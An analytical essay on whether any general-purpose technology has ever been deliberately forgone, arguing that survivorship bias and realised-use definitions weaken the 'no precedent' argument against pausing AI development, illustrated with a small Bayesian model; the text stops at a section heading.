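# Has a general-purpose technology ever been forgone? Hindsight and definition in the case against pausing AI

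## The claim that no general-purpose technology was ever given up

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy uses, that keeps improving, and that makes many further inventions possible. Steam power is the usual first example. Early steam engines pumped water out of mines, and later ones drove mills, trains and ships. People first used electricity for telegraphs and lamps, and it later changed the layout of factories and the work of households. Computers started as calculating machines for armies and government offices and are now part of cars, phones and washing machines. Economists' lists of such technologies reach back to the domestication of plants, and the longer lists have about two dozen entries.

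Many people now count artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology. Some argue that because nobody gave up steam, electricity or computers, nobody will give up AI, and that proposals to pause its development are therefore unrealistic. Such proposals have been public since at least 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on.

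The claim suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough for someone to record them. People recognise general-purpose technologies by their wide use, so economists would never have listed one that was stopped in its early years. Similarly, a listener who compares the 1965 songs still on the radio with everything released last week will conclude that songwriting has declined, because stations no longer play the bad songs of 1965.

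Definitions can make the problem worse. If "general-purpose technology" means one that has already spread through the economy, no technology stopped before it spread can be a counterexample. Whether this definitional exclusion applies depends on which of the economists' definitions is used. Neither hindsight nor definitional exclusion proves that anyone ever stopped such a technology, but a list that leaves out stopped technologies would look the same whether there had been none or fifty.

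### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs:

1. No society has ever forgone a general-purpose technology.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology.
3. Therefore societies will not pause AI, or cannot.

Step 1 is the no-precedent claim, and the whole inference is the no-precedent argument. To forgo a technology is to choose to leave it undeveloped, stop it, or give it up when one could have pursued it. Technical failure and replacement by something better do not count. Excluding technical failure matters because much of what limited technology in the past was physical difficulty, which is not evidence of whether people can restrain themselves. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AI that matches or surpasses people in general, remarks that we are used to nature limiting technology by making it very hard to develop.

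Few people dispute step 2. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, says the prevailing view among AI researchers is that AI is a general-purpose technology that will create jobs and raise productivity. The paper challenges the promise of shared gains, noting that productivity rose and wages stagnated when power looms displaced hand-weavers, but it does not dispute the classification.

However, "AI" in step 2 covers systems that people already use for all sorts of work, while in step 3 it usually means more powerful systems that do not exist yet. *Keep the Future Human* distinguishes the two, proposing that societies manage the general, powerful systems they already have and prohibit only the further step to systems that exceed human abilities. Someone could accept that today's AI is here to stay, as electricity is, and still ask whether those more powerful systems must be built.

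Getting from steps 1 and 2 to step 3 also requires two assumptions that usually go unstated. The first is that the known general-purpose technologies form a suitable reference class, meaning the set of past cases from which to forecast a new one. The survivorship-bias objection challenges this assumption. The second, which is doubtful, is that pausing a technology amounts to forgoing it. In 1974 the scientists who had just learned to splice DNA halted some of their own experiments, and they resumed only after agreeing on safety rules at Asilomar, California, the following year. Thierry (2026) opens a social-media thread against the idea that AI is inevitable with this episode. Biotechnology now appears on the longer lists of general-purpose technologies, so part of one was paused in its infancy without being given up. The halt is a modest precedent because it was voluntary, partial and short,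 but it shows that step 1 could be true and step 3 false.

Whether the claim counts against a pause also depends on the kind of pause proposed. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 online debate, describes one version in which the leading laboratory uses its head start for safety work, which it could in theory do alone. In another, a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration allows small AI systems with little scrutiny and monitors the most advanced ones closely. A society could do either without giving up AI.

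### Impossible, unlikely or unwise

People who reject a pause may mean that it is impossible, unlikely, or unwise. A count of past cases is evidence only about the first two, and it is weak evidence that a pause is impossible. Two dozen cases without an exception can make an exception in the next case less likely but can't rule it out, especially when nobody knows how the two dozen were chosen.

Whether a pause would be unwise depends on its benefits and harms. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, uses history to argue that technology makes lives better. Even if this is true of every technology ever adopted, it is a reason not to want a pause and leaves open whether governments could bring one about.

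In practice, some writers judge whether a pause is likely separately from whether it would be good. One 2023 essay against a pause explicitly separates two objections: a global pause is unlikely, and it would do harm if it happened, because enforcing it would raise the risk of a permanent tyranny. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an undated forum post, pairs the opposite forecast with a similar worry. Its author thinks a pause or slowdown "seems pretty likely" after a string of security incidents, and has become more wary of pausing.

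Some replies to the claim that stopping AI is "impossible" don't rely on history. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that people can stop AI if they target the chips. *Keep the Future Human* argues that the only known way to build powerful general AI is through enormous computations, which are difficult and expensive, so in a sense it is easy not to do them. It also grants that competition makes it very hard for any one party to stop alone, and that developers can usually escape a local ban by moving elsewhere. That difficulty is serious, but it comes from rivalry between countries and companies, and it would be just as serious if many general-purpose technologies had been abandoned in the past.

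### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

The claim often appears without historical evidence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists "AI is inevitable" among the assumptions that ran through the US Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that his company could either give people and institutions time to come to grips with the technology or build a very powerful system in secret and release it to the world all at once. The study calls this a false dichotomy and notes that Altman takes AI's inevitability for granted without ever stating it outright. Not every witness shared that assumption, and two of them, the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

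Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, describes how past technologies spread in his book on AI and synthetic biology. In the summary published as Next Big Idea Club's *The Coming Wave*, they start with a few precarious experiments, prove valuable, get cheaper and spread across the world. He says "Proliferation like this is the default" and expects it again. Calling it the default means that it is likely, which leaves room for exceptions. A review in Issues in Science and Technology interprets him more starkly, as saying that any effort to contain a technology is fighting the tide, and objects that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic. Suleyman's account also starts from technologies that did spread, so it would miss an experiment that somebody shut down after five years.

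Gerald Monroe bet money on the boldest version of the claim in the comments under that 2023 essay against a pause. He was arguing with David Manheim, a researcher who favoured international limits on AI, about whether the world could agree to such limits. Manheim pointed to nuclear arms treaties. Monroe answered that there were no cases of "very powerful, short term useful, profitable or military technologies" that anyone had effectively banned in the last 150 years, and bet up to $1,000 that Manheim could not find one. Manheim offered CFCs (the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer) and human cloning. He admitted that neither was quite what Monroe had in mind, though he thought both technically qualified, and added that the terms were too imprecise to settle the bet to everyone's satisfaction. In his next reply, Monroe asked about Manheim's engineering experience and did not address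 either example.

Manheim was right about the terms. Monroe's class of powerful, profitable or military technologies is much wider than the class of general-purpose ones, so his claim was easier to refute than step 1. But "very powerful" and "effectively banned" are both loose enough that someone could use them to dismiss a counterexample after the fact. Thierry's thread lists laser weapons designed to blind soldiers, which the major powers agreed to ban in 1995, and the American supersonic airliner, whose funding Congress cut in 1971. These are reasonable replies to anyone who says that no technology can be stopped, but they do not refute the no-precedent claim, since nobody expected blinding lasers to be used across most of an economy.

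Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, are much more cautious. They ask whether AI that could replace most human labour would make the economy grow about ten times faster, and they treat regulation as one thing that might prevent this. They call the record of regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold "sparse", since people have developed few such technologies, if any. The nearest cases they find are the farming techniques of the Neolithic and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep those machines to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans as futile in the 1840s.

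England tried to deny rivals machines it was visibly profiting from and had no wish to stop using, so the case is good evidence about withholding a technology from others but poor evidence about forgoing one. Erdil and Besiroglu also chose their analogues from technologies that did transform production, which introduces survivorship bias. They judge it "unlikely", though possible, that regulation will block explosive growth, but they base this mostly on AI's enormous value, its military uses, and the falling cost of training AI systems, rather than on the analogues. They accept that regulation may delay the economic effects but doubt that it could do so for several decades, so their argument is compatible with a pause of a few years.

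The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants the world to build the means to shut down dangerous AI development, but in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) also concede that there are no perfect historical analogies for this. The technologies in comparable cases often had little short-term benefit, they say, while AI will probably bring large economic and military gains well before the point where they think progress must stop. AI may also need closer monitoring, because the same infrastructure has many harmless uses. As partial precedents they offer the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting substances. Even these need care, because the Soviet Union signed treaties against developing biological weapons and then went on developing them, as *muddling along is more likely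 than dystopia*, another essay on the feasibility of a pause, observes.

This concession is more damaging than Monroe's bet, and correcting for survivorship bias does not remove the problem. If societies mostly stop technologies they can easily do without, a long list of stopped technologies would be little evidence that they could stop one that promises great wealth and military power.

### Three ways to forgo a technology

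A society can forgo a technology by never developing it, by stopping it early, or by giving it up after wide use. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecasting paper that counts deliberate slowing among the obstacles to advanced AI, gives examples that help distinguish these cases, though not all of them were deliberate choices.

The paper cites the wheel in Mesoamerica, phonetic alphabets in China and iced drinks in Europe as technologies that a civilisation could have invented but did not. These are odd examples of restraint, because to forgo something, people must see the possibility and turn it down. The paper gives no sign that anyone in Mesoamerica considered the wheel and rejected it. Human reproductive cloning comes closer, since scientists could see the prospect and many countries passed laws against it.

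A technology stopped early leaves more behind, such as prototypes, budgets and minutes of meetings. The American supersonic airliner is one example. Another is Project Orion, a plan from the 1950s and 1960s for a spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* mentions it alongside atomic gardening and the use of nuclear blasts in construction. The forecasting paper adds human germline editing, which changes the DNA that children inherit, and consumer genetic testing in the United States, which it counts as held back only from 2013 to 2017. The interruption to genetic testing was a pause in the ordinary sense of the word. Nuclear power, which the paper lists as held below its potential since the 1970s, is harder to classify because some countries stopped building reactors while others continued.

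Giving up a technology after wide use is the rarest way to forgo it and the easiest to notice. CFCs were used in refrigerators and spray cans around the world before governments phased them out. If any country had dismantled its electric grid on principle, economic historians would know about it.

The no-precedent claim is therefore strong for technologies already in wide use. They are on the lists, historians have studied them closely, and nobody has produced a case of the whole world dropping one. The claim is much weaker for technologies stopped early, since the lists would omit them whether or not they existed, and those never developed may have left hardly any trace. A pause on AI systems beyond today's would belong to these last two groups, where the record is poor. The absence of any precedent should count for a great deal against a proposal to withdraw the AI that people already use,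 because the record of widely used technologies is good.

### What a judge of the argument has to decide

The questions below depend on one another, so their order matters. For instance, if the definition of a general-purpose technology excludes technologies that were stopped, there is no point in searching for a stopped example.

1. What counts as a general-purpose technology, and could something qualify that never reached wide use?
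2. If it could, how many might people have stopped without leaving a mark on the usual lists?
3. Which technologies did informed people expect to have very wide uses, judging by what they knew at the time?
4. Did anyone deliberately forgo one of those, or did it fail on technical grounds or lose to something better?
5. How should the count treat a technology that one region gave up and another kept?
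6. How much of the case against a pause rests on precedent, and how much on money, military advantage and rivalry?
7. Which AI systems would a pause cover, for how long, and which past cases do they resemble?

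## Choosing a definition that leaves the question open

Economists define general-purpose technologies in several ways. For most purposes the choice of definition hardly matters, because the usual ones all include steam and electricity, but it affects the no-precedent claim, because only some of them could include a technology that people stopped in its early years.

### "Are used" and "can be used"

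The usual starting point is *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), which tries to explain why whole eras of growth seem to depend on a few key technologies. It gives these technologies three characteristics. Pervasiveness means that many industries use the technology as an input. Potential for improvement means that continued work and experience make it cheaper and better. Innovational complementarity means that an advance in the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. The electric motor had all three. It saved energy, but factory owners gained more from redesigning their plants around it. A steam engine drove machines through belts and shafts, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it, but a machine with its own motor could go wherever the work required.

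The paper supports two readings of pervasiveness. Its abstract describes technologies that "are used as inputs by many downstream sectors", but the introduction has "can be used", and a later passage refers to a function that is vital to many "existing or potential products". A technology stopped in its second year does not meet the first wording, but it could meet the other two if many industries could have used it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg did not need to choose between the readings because their examples, steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors, had all spread.

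Later writers mostly define general-purpose technologies by their actual use, apparently without noticing that they had a choice. The Economist's *The AI boom* restates the first characteristic as a requirement that the technology "must be used in many industries". *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), by the National Science Board, which oversees the main US science-funding agency, begins with "widely used" but then adds "capable of" improving and of enabling innovation, so only its first condition depends on what has already happened. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that these technologies "are widely adopted". Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes them as having many uses and raising productivity throughout the economy.

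These definitions all work as descriptions of steam or electricity, but using one of them to show that no general-purpose technology was ever stopped assumes much of the conclusion.

### Definitions by effect

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, define the term more strictly, reserving it for new ways of making and inventing things that have a "protracted aggregate impact", meaning a lasting effect on the economy as a whole. A technology stopped in the laboratory has no such effect, however promising it was.

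In the working-paper version, Jovanovic and Rousseau also date the start of a technology's era to when it reaches one per cent diffusion in the median sector. By this measure, the electrical era began in 1894 and the information technology era in 1971. A technology could pass this threshold and still be stopped, but they apply it to two technologies they had picked because both had spread. It therefore dates the start of a known success and does not decide which technologies count as general-purpose.

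Years can pass between that first one per cent and wide use. According to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of installed horsepower in the United States at the turn of the century and more than 80 per cent by 1930. A government that banned them in 1900 would have acted six years into the electrical era but before most of the benefits arrived.

In their 2018 review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey object to including aggregate effects in the definition. If only technologies with large effects count as general-purpose, they argue, nobody can ask whether general-purpose technologies always have large effects. They compare this to older models of economic growth, in which any change in technology had to change productivity at the same moment. Economists later found that the two did not always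 move together, and could not use those models to study why. Lasers are their example of a technology that a definition based on effects would miss. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, which made many other developments possible but fitted into the existing economy so easily that they caused no upheaval.

The same reasoning applies to wide use, although Bekar and colleagues do not take it that far. If the class includes only technologies that became widely used, nobody can use it to test whether technologies of that kind always do, which is the question the no-precedent claim is supposed to answer.

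### The six characteristics

In place of effects, Bekar and colleagues identify a general-purpose technology by six characteristics:

1. It develops together with a cluster of technologies that support it, as computers help to design the chips that go into computers.
2. It makes possible many inventions that are not part of it, as electricity did with the computer.
3. Some of the technologies it makes possible transform economic, social or political life.
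4. It has no close substitutes.
5. It has a wide array of applications, either because it has many uses or because much of the economy needs its single use.
6. It starts out crude and grows more complex.

Bekar and colleagues compress the list into two short definitions. The narrower one says the technology "has many uses across most of the economy", and the wider one says it "is widely used across most of the economy". They prefer the wider definition, which includes technologies with a single broad purpose, such as the printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship. Both definitions describe a technology that is already in use.

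An earlier definition by the same three economists, from a 2005 book, explicitly includes change over time. Under this definition, the technology has much scope for improvement at first and "eventually comes to be widely used" (quoted in Korzinov and Savin, 2016, *Pervasive Enough?*). Whether a young technology qualifies therefore depends on whether it will spread, so one that somebody is going to stop does not qualify.

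The fourth characteristic, having no close substitutes, is a problem even for technologies in wide use. A society can give up a technology most easily when something else will do the same job, but a defender of the no-precedent claim can then reply that the technology had a close substitute and so never qualified. Bekar and colleagues reduce this problem by considering only the substitutes available at the time. For example, the three-masted ship had no close substitute for ocean crossings until the iron steamship arrived in the nineteenth century.

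Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, drop the criterion. They point out that everyone accepts electricity as a general-purpose technology, yet in the 1930s the gas and electricity industries fought hard for the household market. Their own list keeps scope for improvement, variety of uses and several kinds of complementarity. They were assessing whether 5G mobile networks might become a general-purpose technology, so they had to consider technologies whose future was open, and they write of "proto" and "failed" general-purpose technologies. A strict realised-use definition would not allow for a failed one.

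### A ban on computers in 1950

Bekar and colleagues illustrate the sixth characteristic with the electronic computer. They say it was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, though people can argue about when it became one. Suppose the world's governments had banned electronic computers in 1950 and enforced the ban. If an economist in that world listed the general-purpose technologies forty years later, would computers belong on the list?

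Computers banned in 1950 do not qualify as a general-purpose technology under the six characteristics. The computer of 1950 was crude, as the sixth requires, but it lacked the wide array of applications and the transforming descendants, and after the ban it never acquires them. It fails both short definitions for the same reason. It fails the 2005 definition because the ban prevents what that definition says must "eventually" happen. It has no aggregate impact, and the ban comes 21 years before Jovanovic and Rousseau's starting date for the era of information technology. In the real world, people were already using large computers to predict the winner of the 1952 presidential election, but few industries had a use for them.

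Only the "can be used" reading puts the computer on the list. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that almost any electromechanical system, such as a watch or a washing machine, turns an input into a result through a series of steps, and that circuits built on binary logic can in principle perform most of those steps. This was as true in 1950 as in 1990. The economist's world has therefore forgone one of the most important technologies of the century, yet under any of the other definitions the economist can report in good faith that no general-purpose technology was ever forgone.

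However, this potential would have been very hard to establish in 1950. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg themselves write that the wide use of binary logic outside computing was "by no means obvious until not long ago". Accounting already looked like computing, and banks were early customers, but hardly anyone would have described mixing fuel and air in a car engine as computing. They say the wide use of rotary motion, which steam engines and then electric motors supplied, was not obvious either, because sewing, polishing and cutting did not look like jobs for a turning shaft.

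The potential also depended on cost. Replacing mechanical parts with logic circuits often takes far more components, and made sense only because components became so cheap. A kilobit of memory cost more than four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent by the time Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote. A ban in 1950 would have prevented that fall in price and most of the evidence that computers could be useful nearly everywhere.

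If the ban came in 1990 instead, nearly all the definitions would count the banned technology as a forgone general-purpose technology. The case would still be disputable under the definition by aggregate impact, since Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote in 2005 that computers seemed only then to be showing up in the productivity figures.

The table applies the definitions to the three ways of forgoing a technology.

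| Definition | Never developed | Stopped early | Given up after wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, "are used" | Excluded | Excluded | Possible |
| Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, "can be used" | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Jovanovic and Rousseau, protracted aggregate impact | Excluded | Excluded | Possible once the effects have appeared |
| Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005), "eventually" widely used | Excluded | Excluded | Possible |
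| Bekar and colleagues, six characteristics and both short definitions | Excluded | Excluded | Possible if the technology had no close substitute at the time |
| Cave and colleagues, variety of uses without the test of substitutes | Unclear | Possible, since they allow for failed ones | Possible |

Under a realised-use definition, a technology counts as general-purpose only once it has been widely used, so by definition nobody has ever declined to develop one or stopped one early. The definition does allow for giving one up after wide use, so the fact that nobody has done so is a historical finding.

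A realised-use definition also makes the second step of the no-precedent argument, that AI is a general-purpose technology, harder to defend. Today's AI may qualify, but more powerful systems that nobody has built do not, for the same reason that the computer of 1950 does not.

A defender can fairly answer that a general-purpose technology is more than any one machine. Bekar and colleagues describe it as an evolving body of knowledge, usually embodied in many devices that work together. On this view, future AI systems belong to a technology that people already use. But then pausing the next systems would leave that technology in place, much as the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons left the laser in place, and the record of technologies that nobody gave up entirely would have little bearing on the pause. If potential is enough to make something a general-purpose technology, the unbuilt systems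 qualify easily, but so does every stopped technology with similar potential, and the usual lists omit those.

### The cost of defining by potential

Economists can work with a definition based on potential, which might solve the problem. Korzinov and Savin built a model of invention in which a product becomes possible once researchers discover how to combine all the technologies it needs. Their potential general-purpose technology is the one that could enter every type of product by at least one route, but they stress that there is "no guarantee" that it will. Whether it does depends on how knowledge spreads, how much researchers concentrate on the same lines of work, and how much the expected returns on different products fluctuate. In this model, a technology can count as general-purpose because of its potential even if it never spreads.

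But Korzinov and Savin know which technology has the widest potential because they draw the network of possible combinations themselves before the simulation starts, and historians have no such network. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, three economists who study AI, concede that economic models offer little insight into when the next big idea will arrive, and that their tools become useful once somebody has identified a general-purpose technology.

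Bekar and colleagues say that whether a technology fulfils its potential depends on its internal nature, its interaction with other technologies, and how efficient people can make it. Informed observers can sometimes judge a technology's internal nature early on, as they did with biotechnology, though computers and the internet came as surprises. Efficiency is harder to judge early because people discover it by trying. Hydrogen fuel cells, in their view, had much of the necessary potential, but have so far not become efficient enough to spread. When somebody stops a technology early, nobody learns how efficient it could have become, so nobody can say whether it would have spread as computers did or failed to spread, as fuel cells have so far.

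Researchers have tried to measure a technology's potential instead of guessing it. Youtie et al. devised a Generality Index and applied it to nanotechnology while its future was still uncertain. But an attempt to measure the generality of electricity, which is already known to be general-purpose, gave a discouraging result. In 2004 the economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined how widely later patents cited electrical ones and found that electrical patents scored lower for generality than others. They concluded that the results contradicted the idea of electricity as a general-purpose technology.

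Bekar and colleagues reply that patents for radios, televisions and household machines did not typically mention that these devices depended on electricity, and that the study left out computers and communications for lack of data. They are surely right about electricity. But if patent citations can fail to show electricity's importance long after it spread, they are unlikely to settle how much potential a technology had when people worked on it for only five years before dropping it.

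Guesses about a technology's potential can be too generous or too strict. A historian who counts every abandoned technology that had enthusiastic backers will include many that would have failed anyway, while one who counts only the obvious cases will miss surprises like the computer. Without a rule for which technologies to count, a supporter of a pause can claim that any cancelled project would have been as important as electricity, an opponent can dismiss them all as hype, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

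A workable rule is to look for candidates, meaning technologies that informed people at the time expected to have very wide uses. Letters, budgets and official reports record such expectations, so both sides can check them. Bekar and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Karl Popper to make a related point about proof. Failing to find an angel doesn't disprove that angels exist, but a search can disprove that a visible angel is in this room. Likewise, failing to find a forgone general-purpose technology is evidence that there are none only if people agreed beforehand where to look and what would count.

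The rule has two drawbacks. If the computer's wide uses really did surprise people, the rule would not count a 1950 ban on computers as forgoing a candidate, although the loss would have been enormous. Missing such cases favours the no-precedent claim. The rule also admits technologies that experts overrated, which works against the claim. This second drawback is smaller than it looks, because the dispute about AI is over whether societies can turn down something they expect to be extremely useful. People who stopped a technology they expected to transform the economy showed that restraint, even if their expectations were too high.

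### Whether the class holds together

Some economic historians doubt that general-purpose technologies form a meaningful class. Bekar and colleagues take Alexander Field's 2011 criticism as representative. Field notes that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have large economic effects, while an invention with many purposes, such as the felt-tipped pen, can have trivial ones. So generality of purpose does not identify the inventions that matter. He also questions whether the histories of steam, electricity and information technology are similar enough to put them in one category. If he is right, "no general-purpose technology was ever forgone" describes a set of things with little in common and offers no guidance about the next one.

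Bekar and colleagues answer that the felt-tipped pen has many close substitutes and so lacks the fourth characteristic, and that their account allows technologies outside the class to have large effects. They defend grouping steam, electricity and computers together because every theory ignores some differences. Economists, for example, find it useful to group firms into monopolies and competitive industries, although no two firms are alike. Bekar and colleagues accept that technologies range continuously from the very specific to the very general, with general-purpose technologies at one extreme, so some will always be "almost, but not quite" members. Jovanovic and Rousseau also see the difference as one of degree, since most technologies have each of the three characteristics in their own definition to some extent.

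This is a reasonable defence of using the concept to study growth, since misclassifying one borderline technology changes little in a growth model. But one borderline technology may decide whether it is true that no general-purpose technology has ever been forgone. Stopped technologies are also especially likely to be borderline, since nobody developed them far enough to show what they could do.

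The boundary is blurred even for technologies that succeeded. Mokyr (2006), an economic historian reviewing the 2005 book, called a general-purpose technology a technique that complements a lot of other techniques, and said the reader must decide how many is a lot. He wondered why ships were on the list and screws were not, when almost every mechanical device uses screws. Bekar and colleagues later replied that screws, like felt-tipped pens, don't qualify because they have close enough substitutes, but that reply depends on the criterion that Cave and colleagues reject.

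Field's doubt about the common category is more damaging here than in its original setting. Economists chose the characteristics that define the class in order to study growth. Some of these characteristics plausibly affect whether a society could refuse a technology, since many people will resist losing one that has no substitutes and that many industries depend on. But a government deciding whether to ban a technology would also want to know how easily others could build it in secret, how much equipment it needs and whether it frightens voters, and the definitions don't cover these. Even a complete list of general-purpose technologies might therefore be a poor reference class for forecasting restraint.

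### Short lists and long lists

Economists also disagree about how many general-purpose technologies there have been. Some recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, more controversially, information and communications technology. Kishtainy uses this short list. Others count many more, from the water wheel to the internet. Bekar and colleagues favour a long list because they want to study how these technologies overlap, compete and replace one another, and a narrow definition usually leaves only one per era.

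On the short list, the no-precedent claim means that industrial societies did not refuse steam, electricity or computing. This is true, and these are probably the closest comparisons for people who expect AI to transform the whole economy. But three adoptions in a row would be unsurprising even if societies refused one in ten such technologies.

The long list gives the claim more cases, but some are of doubtful value because a people who saw bronze or writing and turned it down may have left no record of it. The list also includes technologies that the world has largely stopped using. The three-masted sailing ship has almost disappeared, and the Victorian steam engine survives only in specialised niches. Neither counts as forgone, because something better replaced it, but the claim has to be worded carefully to allow for such cases. People have abandoned general-purpose technologies, though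 as far as anyone knows only when they had a replacement.

A longer list also lowers the standard for a counterexample. If railways and sailing ships are general-purpose technologies, a stopped technology needs only to have had as much potential as a railway, whereas on the short list it would have to rival electricity. People who cite two dozen precedents and then dismiss every proposed exception as less important than electricity are using the long list to count precedents and the short one to judge exceptions. Either list is defensible, but the same standard has to apply to the technologies people adopted and the ones they turned down.

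## Calculating how much selection distorts the record

Survivorship bias weakens the no-precedent claim, and a small model can show by how much. The model is only an illustration devised for this question, and anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change its value and recalculate.

### The model

A potential general-purpose technology is one that would have spread through most of an economy if nobody had intervened. The stopping rate, r, is the share of these technologies that people stop before they reach wide use. The rest spread, and economists list all of them. Economists also recognise a few of the stopped ones as general-purpose technologies that somebody gave up, and the recording probability, d, is the chance that a stopped technology is recognised in this way.

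Suppose people stopped 20 of 100 potential technologies, and economists recognised all 80 that spread but only two of the 20 that were stopped. The economists' list would have 82 entries, and stopped technologies would make up 2.4 per cent of it, although the true stopping rate was 20 per cent. A historian who estimated the rate from the list would underestimate it by a factor of about eight.

The same sum in symbols, with q for the share of stopped technologies on the list, is:

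q = rd / (rd + 1 − r)

The top of the fraction is the stopped technologies that economists recognised, and the bottom is those plus the technologies that spread. If d is 1, economists list every stopped technology, so q equals r and the list is accurate. If d is 0, q is 0 whatever r is.

### What 24 entries without an exception rule out

The longest list in common use comes from the 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, say that 24 technologies meet the book's criteria, including the wheel, the printing press and electricity. To give the no-precedent claim the benefit of the doubt, we can assume that nobody ever forwent any of the 24.

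If a share q of listed technologies had been stopped, the chance that 24 entries would include no stopped technologies would be (1 − q)^24. If q is 5 per cent, that chance is 29 per cent, so a list with none would be unremarkable. If q is 20 per cent, the chance is only about half of one per cent.

Statisticians often rule out any share q that would give the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest share not ruled out is called the 95 per cent upper bound. For a list of 24 with no exceptions, it is the solution to (1 − q)^24 = 0.05. The 24th root of 0.05 is 0.883, so the upper bound is about 11.7 per cent.

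That is a limit on the share of stopped technologies on the list, and the argument about AI needs a limit on the share in history. Rearranging the first formula gives:

r = q / (q + d(1 − q))

For a recording probability of one in ten, this is 0.117 / (0.117 + 0.1 × 0.883), or 57 per cent. The table gives the results for other probabilities.

| Recording probability (d) | Highest stopping rate the list allows | Stopped technologies this implies, beside the 24 |
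|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | about 3 |
| 0.1 | 57% | about 32 |
| 0.01 | 93% | about 320 |
| 0 | no limit | any number |

The last column may be easier to understand than the percentages. In the first three rows, we would expect the list to include about three stopped technologies, but it includes none. Three missing entries correspond to three stopped technologies if economists recognise every one, and to about 320 if they recognise one in a hundred.

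These figures are the shares of potential general-purpose technologies that people could have stopped without making the list look odd, and they are large when d is low. They are not estimates, so they don't imply that people probably stopped 57 per cent, or 93 per cent, of such technologies.

The count of 24 is also debatable. Mokyr, reviewing the 2005 book, wondered whether factory production, one of the entries, is a technique at all, and why the wheel qualifies when the pulley, the lever and the ball-bearing do not. Small changes to the count have little effect on the bound on q. It would be 14 per cent with 20 entries and 9.5 per cent with 30. But if only steam, electricity and information technology qualify, the bound rises to 63 per cent, even assuming that every stopped technology is on record.

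### "Never stopped" against "one in five stopped"

An upper bound shows what the list rules out, but not how much the list should change anyone's mind. Comparing two specific histories helps with that. In one, people never stopped a potential general-purpose technology, so r is 0. In the other, they stopped one in five, so r is 0.2.

If people never stopped a general-purpose technology, a list of 24 is certain to contain no stopped ones. If they stopped one in five, the probability of such a list depends on d, the chance that a stopped technology is listed relative to one that went ahead. When d is 1, the chance q that any given entry is a stopped technology is 0.2, and the probability that none of the 24 is stopped is 0.8^24, or 0.0047. When d is 0.1, q is 0.02 / 0.82, or 0.024, and the probability is 0.976^24, or about 0.55. When d is 0, the list is certain to contain no stopped technologies,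 just as it would be if people had never stopped one.

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one history than under the other. By Bayes's rule, a person should multiply the odds they gave before seeing the evidence by this ratio to get their new odds. For someone who thought the two histories equally likely, a ratio of 212 changes the odds from 1 to 1 to 212 to 1, which is a probability of 212/213, or 99.5 per cent.

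| Recording probability (d) | Chance of a clean list if people stopped one in five | Likelihood ratio | "Never stopped", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 212 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 50% |

The drop from 212 to 1.8 is the main result. A recording probability of one in ten, which is not absurdly low, is enough to reduce nearly conclusive evidence to a slight hint.

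When the evidence is this weak, a reader's conclusion depends mostly on their starting opinion. Suppose one person begins 80 per cent confident that nobody ever stopped such a technology and another begins at 20 per cent. If every stopped technology were on record, the list would bring them to 99.9 and 98 per cent, and they would nearly agree. With one in ten on record, they would end at 88 and 31 per cent, still far apart. They would have to settle the question with other evidence, such as what is lost by stopping a technology, who gains from carrying on, or a search of the archives.

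The ratio also never falls below 1. "Never stopped" predicts a clean list with certainty, so selection can at most make another history predict it equally well. Selection therefore weakens the evidence against restraint without providing any for it. The calculation does not support a pause supporter who argues that the list has no stopped technologies on it because people stopped so many of them, and that argument is as large a mistake as the defender's.

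One in five is a fairly high rate to test against. If people stopped only one technology in twenty, then even with every case on record, a list of 24 with none stopped would favour "never stopped" by just 3.4 to 1, which would raise a 50 per cent starting probability to 77 per cent. An unbroken record of this length is strong evidence against frequent restraint but weak evidence against rare restraint, which matters because a pause on AI would need only one exception.

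### How low the recording probability might be

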